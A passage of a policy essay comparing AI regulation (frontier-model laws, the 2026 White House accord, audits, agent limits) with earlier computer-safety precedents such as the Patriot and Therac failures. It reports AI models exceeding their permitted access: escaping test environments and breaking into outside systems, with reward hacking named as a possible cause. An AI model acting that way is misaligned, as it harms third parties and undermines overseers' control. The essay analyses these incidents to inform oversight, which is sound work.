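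The total was about 1,100 deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992. MacKenzie wrote this as 1,100 ± 1,000, because a strict definition could cut it to about 100 and unreported cases could nearly double it. Apart from the North Staffordshire patients, whose number nobody knows exactly, there were 1,075:

| Main cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| People and computers misunderstanding or misusing each other's information | 988 |
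| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 |
| Software errors | 30 |
| Too little information to say | 9 |

Software errors therefore caused under 3 percent of the deaths. But three airliner disasters account for 816 of the total: the Antarctic crash, the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, and the shooting down of an Iranian one in 1988. Without these disasters, the share due to software errors would be about 12 percent.

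Two of the 30 deaths were from Therac-25 overdoses. The other 28 were American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, killed by an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991 after a Patriot air defense system failed to track it. The cause was a tiny rounding error:

1. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.
2. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer cut it short, which made the time about 0.0001 percent too low.
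3. An upgrade for tracking fast missiles made the conversion more accurate, but the programmers left the correction out in one place. Two parts of the tracking calculation now used slightly different times.
4. The difference grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it came to roughly a third of a second, and a Scud travels a long way in that time.

The Army already knew about the problem. It had warned users about "very long run times", but officials assumed that nobody would run a Patriot for that long. Restarting the system would have cleared the error in about a minute. The Army had also sent out corrected software, which arrived the day after the attack.

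MacKenzie thought that the count probably missed many factory deaths, and that software errors were especially easy to miss because they leave no broken part to find. Official records list 10,800 cases a year of serious harm caused by British hospitals, but Gresham College (2018) estimated that the true number is higher. Aviation is easier to check because American investigators examine every accident. A search of their database, described on the blog Shape of Code, found 44 reports from January 2000 to August 2005 that mentioned software, none of which attributed an accident to it.

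The low count could mean that the norms worked, but MacKenzie thought the main reason was that designers distrusted software. Software rarely works properly the first time people use it in earnest, so one would expect it to have caused more deaths than it had. But designers kept computers away from the most dangerous jobs, or surrounded them with hardware interlocks and backups. The interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients before any norm for medical software existed.

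To separate the effects of good norms from those of cautious use, researchers would need to know how much people used each kind of system and compare accident rates with and without the norm among equally cautious users. MacKenzie had no such figures. The distinction matters because caution can fade. MacKenzie called the safety record a self-negating prophecy because designers made computers safe when they believed them dangerous. After a long run without accidents, designers could stop believing this, as those of the Therac-25 already had.

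## AI deployment: which precedents it follows and which it could follow

Governments and companies wrote most rules for the most capable AI models to prevent harms that had not yet happened. The clearest exception is a 2025 California law on companion chatbots, which followed reported suicides. Most of the other rules cover *frontier models*, programs that can write, answer questions and produce software for almost any purpose. These models can also work as *agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, for instance by running programs and using websites.

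### AI rules sorted by trigger

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks over the next eight months. Each company listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and described the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. The companies said they were responding to the risks of future models, not to an accident.

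The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble gives examples of these risks, including major accidents and easier access to chemical and biological weapons.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommends that policymakers consider predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. It also favors more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. SB 53, a less strict bill that Newsom signed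 in September 2025, contains all three. The law's opening findings warn that advanced systems could contribute to hacking, biological attacks or a loss of control, and mention no accident.

New York adopted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. New York's law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in both states were considering bills on "the most severe risks of AI", so the idea predates the incidents of 2026.

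State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, argued for it by citing Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. Setzer's mother blamed the chatbot in a lawsuit, but no court had ruled on the cause when the law passed. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine.

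| Norm | Adopted | Reason given | Binding? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | from 2023 | Dangerous abilities in future models | no | Anticipatory |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | Systemic risks | yes | Anticipatory |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Catastrophic risks | yes | Anticipatory |
| California SB 243 | 2025 | Reported suicides | yes | Reactive |
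| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Severe risks | yes, from 2027 | Anticipatory |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Severe risks | yes, audits from 2028 | Anticipatory |

The last column depends on how broadly one defines the tool, as it did for trading algorithms. If the tool is chatbots in general, and one accepts that a chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, every law in the table came after serious harm. Most would then be neither anticipatory nor reactive, because lawmakers passed them for other reasons. If the tool is a frontier model that could help with weapons or break into computers, the laws came before serious harm.

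### The near misses of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the White House began to reconsider its hands-off AI policy because of a new model's capabilities, before anyone reported an accident. Anthropic had withheld the model, Mythos, from public use over safety concerns. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) links the change to a new class of models that can find security flaws with extraordinary speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, called Mythos "a wakeup call" in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

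In June President Trump signed an order on government review of powerful models before release. A draft had given the government 90 days with each model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, AI adviser Craig McDonogh said Trump put off signing that version after the industry objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

The most serious known incident came the next month, when two OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026)). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. The possible causes OpenAI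 discusses include difficult tasks that left the models no safe way to stop, and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by means its designers did not intend.

Other companies had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into outside systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model went beyond its test environment.

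These events did some harm, since the organizations affected had to deal with a break-in, but they count as near misses because none of these accounts describes a death, an injury or a large loss. The July incident may have resulted from inattention rather than ignorance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

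### Whether the July incident prompted the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

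1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The evidence that the near misses prompted the accord is mostly circumstantial. One internal control is meant to ensure that models do not hack or get into systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino points out that this wording followed disclosures by three signatories. Basu, a reporter, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, but no signatory gave that as a reason.

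The reasons on record are more general. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea there and then wrote the draft.

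The incidents very probably influenced the accord's contents, since a clause about models hacking other systems would be odd otherwise. It is much less certain that they prompted the accord itself. An early draft or a negotiator's account would be better evidence. Either way, the accord was not a response to a disaster.

In December the administration's AI task force agreed dates with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

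| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no set date for finishing their work. The White House statement refers again to models that get into systems "in unexpected ways" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). The report names no incident as the reason for the deadlines.

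Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball concludes that the United States is keeping to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The closest precedent is the SEC's program of reviews for stock exchanges' computers, which was voluntary for 25 years before the SEC made it binding. The accord acknowledges that laws may eventually replace it.

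### Benchmarks with known answers

The NAFEMS benchmarks for stress analysis worked because engineers agreed on the answers. But reasonable people disagree about what a good answer is for most of what people ask a frontier model to do, such as giving advice or writing a report. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science.

Some safety questions do have a known answer, though. A model under test should never break into another company's computers, so the correct number of break-ins is zero. The difficulty is to show that a model which has passed the test so far will keep passing it. Suppose that a developer wants to show that an agent leaves its permitted environment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks:

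1. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of one task without an escape would be 0.999.
2. The chance of 1,000 tasks in a row without an escape would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence.
3. The chance of 3,000 tasks in a row would be about 5 percent, so 3,000 clean tasks would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower.

To show a rate below 1 in a million in the same way, the developer would need about 3 million tasks without a failure. Computers can run that many, whereas nobody could fly an airliner for a billion hours. But the calculation assumes the test tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask for, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to sample from. It also assumes the model behaves the same way in testing as it does in use.

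Benchmarks also test the tool, not how people use it, as the loss of the Sleipner platform showed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that auditors should examine an AI company's security, computing hardware and decision-making along with its models, because a model that looks safe by itself may not be safe in the system around it.

AI benchmarks would therefore work best for narrow questions, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions or whether a companion chatbot follows its procedure for suicidal users. Regulators could require developers to run these tests without first deciding how a model should behave in general.

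### A shutdown order over a discovered fault

When the NRC closed five reactors in 1979, it had the legal power to close them, a requirement that they might not have met, and a way to tell when they could reopen. An AI regulator would need the same three things to suspend a deployment.

The European Union has come closest on legal power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that does not comply. The White House accord created no such power. Even a strong power would be limited, because nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded copies.

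It is harder to say what counts as a fault in a frontier model. The NRC's engineers could show on paper why subtracting one earthquake load from another was wrong. A frontier model's behavior comes from training on large amounts of data, so one alarming answer may be a rare accident or a sign of a general problem. Incidents like the one in July are easier to judge, because everyone agrees that a model should not break into another company's systems.

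The comparison is weakest on the conditions for restarting. Engineers could replace the faulty subroutine and analyze the pipes again. A developer can retrain a model or put tighter controls around it, but there is no single line of code to correct, and if no further incidents occur, that could mean only that nobody has yet given the model a task that makes it fail. The regulator would have to accept a statistical answer like the one above.

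The precedent suits AI rather well in two respects. The NRC worried that one error could disable main and backup systems together. Thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and some may check it with a second copy, so a single fault could be present in every copy at once. A shutdown might also cost less, because an AI company could often return its customers to the previous version of a model if that version did not have the same fault.

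### Approval before use

Aircraft approval starts with a list of what each system does and what would happen if it failed, which is used to assign the system a safety level from A to E. A manufacturer can write that list for a fuel system, but nobody can write one for a program that might draft a wedding speech and later control a company's servers, so nobody can assign the program a single level.

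One way to regulate general-purpose models is to approve their uses instead of the models themselves. The FAA already has to approve software in an airliner, whether people or AI wrote it, and the FDA can regulate an AI program that plans radiotherapy. This works wherever a strong regulator exists, but it doesn't cover dangers that come from the model itself, such as skill at finding security flaws, because they don't depend on any approved use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act target those dangers, but neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The June order gives the government early access to a model, but not the power to refuse approval that the FAA has.

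Approval would also be slow compared with the technology. The current edition of the aircraft software standard is nearly fifteen years old. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Illinois's annual audits could therefore be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management at intervals, review the system again after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

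Faster approval would not have prevented the July incident, because the models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any regulator would have decided whether to let the public use them. With an airliner, most of the danger comes after approval, although test pilots take risks. A frontier model may be dangerous as soon as its developer connects it to a network, and the tests a regulator would demand are themselves hazardous. Approval rules would have to cover use and testing inside the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits do.

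Current arrangements are closer to inspection than to approval. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements go further than the aircraft system in one way, because the assessors, unlike Boeing's, do not work for the company whose product they examine. But the companies granted this access themselves, and none of the assessors can stop a release.

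Access alone may not be enough if nobody tells the auditors how people are using a system, as happened at the hospital in Panama. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
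- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

They also suggest a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress created that body in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, so even a plan for acting early on AI would be modeled partly on a response to disaster.

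The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes evaluations, audits and conditions for government purchases without spelling out the other steps they depend on. The first edition of the aircraft software standard had a similar weakness.

### Automatic limits on actions

The SEC's market access rule may be the most useful precedent for AI agents, because its checks do not require knowing why a program acted. AI agents are general-purpose and there is no agreed standard for their correct behavior, but this matters less for these checks than for benchmarks.

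Suppose that a company lets an agent buy office supplies. A separate program handles the payments and allows only approved suppliers, orders of up to $500, and $2,000 a day in total. One morning the agent misreads a stock figure and keeps placing the same $400 order:

1. Each order is below $500 and goes to an approved supplier, so it passes the first two checks.
2. After five orders, the day's total is $2,000.
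3. The payment program rejects the sixth order and all that follow, and alerts a person.

The mistake costs at most $2,000, and nobody had to predict it.

The broker's checks work because every order has a dollar value that a computer can add up. An agent may do harm without spending anything, such as by giving a patient dangerous advice or deleting the wrong file. For these cases a company would have to limit the agent's permissions instead, for example by letting it read files but not delete them, and every permission the company withheld would make the agent less useful.

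Limits on each user also don't control what many users do together, and they wouldn't have done so in the crash of 1987. If 10,000 companies used the same agent and it made the same mistake for all of them on the same morning, they would place $20 million of unwanted orders without any company exceeding its limit. The agent's developer or the operator of a shared payment system would need to monitor the total, because no one else could see it.

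The most important difference is that an AI agent may get around the limit, whereas Knight Capital's runaway program did not look for a way past its price collar. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was meant to limit their actions. A limit on an AI agent would need to be separate from the agent, as the Therac-20's interlocks were from its software, and someone would have to test it against a model that was trying to get out.

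Existing AI rules contain little of this. The accord requires controls to keep models out of other systems, but leaves each company to write its own minimum standards by the end of January 2027. The SEC also let brokers choose their own limits, and one of Knight's limits could not stop an order. A regulator could therefore ask companies to demonstrate that a limit works instead of certifying that they have one.

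### The dispute over early rules

Brundage and colleagues want a system of audits in place without waiting for a catastrophe to prompt it. They argue that AI companies today face less outside scrutiny than makers of consumer products or companies that publish accounts, and that outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety claims from public information. They think audits would also help the industry by giving customers and insurers more reason to trust its products. Some contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from such a system, but the argument does not depend on their motives.

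Others expect a disaster to come first, which fits the history as Schneier and Ottenheimer and Lupo tell it. The AI laws of the past two years are evidence against the simplest form of this view, because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all adopted binding rules for frontier models before any such model had caused a catastrophe. A defender of the view could reply that these laws mostly require developers to publish, report and submit to audits, and that regulators will gain the power to refuse approval only after a disaster. The federal review was shortened from 90 days to 30, which fits that reply.

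If a disaster did come, legislators would have existing frameworks and bills ready to use, as they had the drug reformers' bill in 1937. This is a reason to work out good rules now, even if nobody seems likely to adopt them soon.

Learning from disasters also assumes that people can recover from the first one. According to Basu, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A regulator could not wait for a harm of that size and then write a better rule. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some harms could be irreversible, but say experts disagree about how likely they are. That uncertainty weakens the case for costly rules, because one can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. It weakens the case for incident reports and audits less, because they cost less and would help to show how large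 the risk is.

Some campaigners think audits are far from enough. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a movement called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. None of the four precedents goes that far. Even the NRC's shutdown order was not meant to slow the nuclear industry as a whole.

Critics of early rules fear that legislators will regulate the wrong things. Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Bommasani and colleagues reply in effect that waiting is also risky, because early choices about a technology become hard to change. They recommend thresholds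 that policymakers can revise, which is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct.

The record so far partly supports both sides. The developers' first frameworks dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and models that escape human control, while the deaths that led to the first reactive law involved lonely or troubled people talking to chatbots. Critics can fairly say that the early rules missed this. But the people who wrote rules about hacking and loss of control before 2026 were right about the danger, since within a year or two models under test were breaking into other companies' systems.
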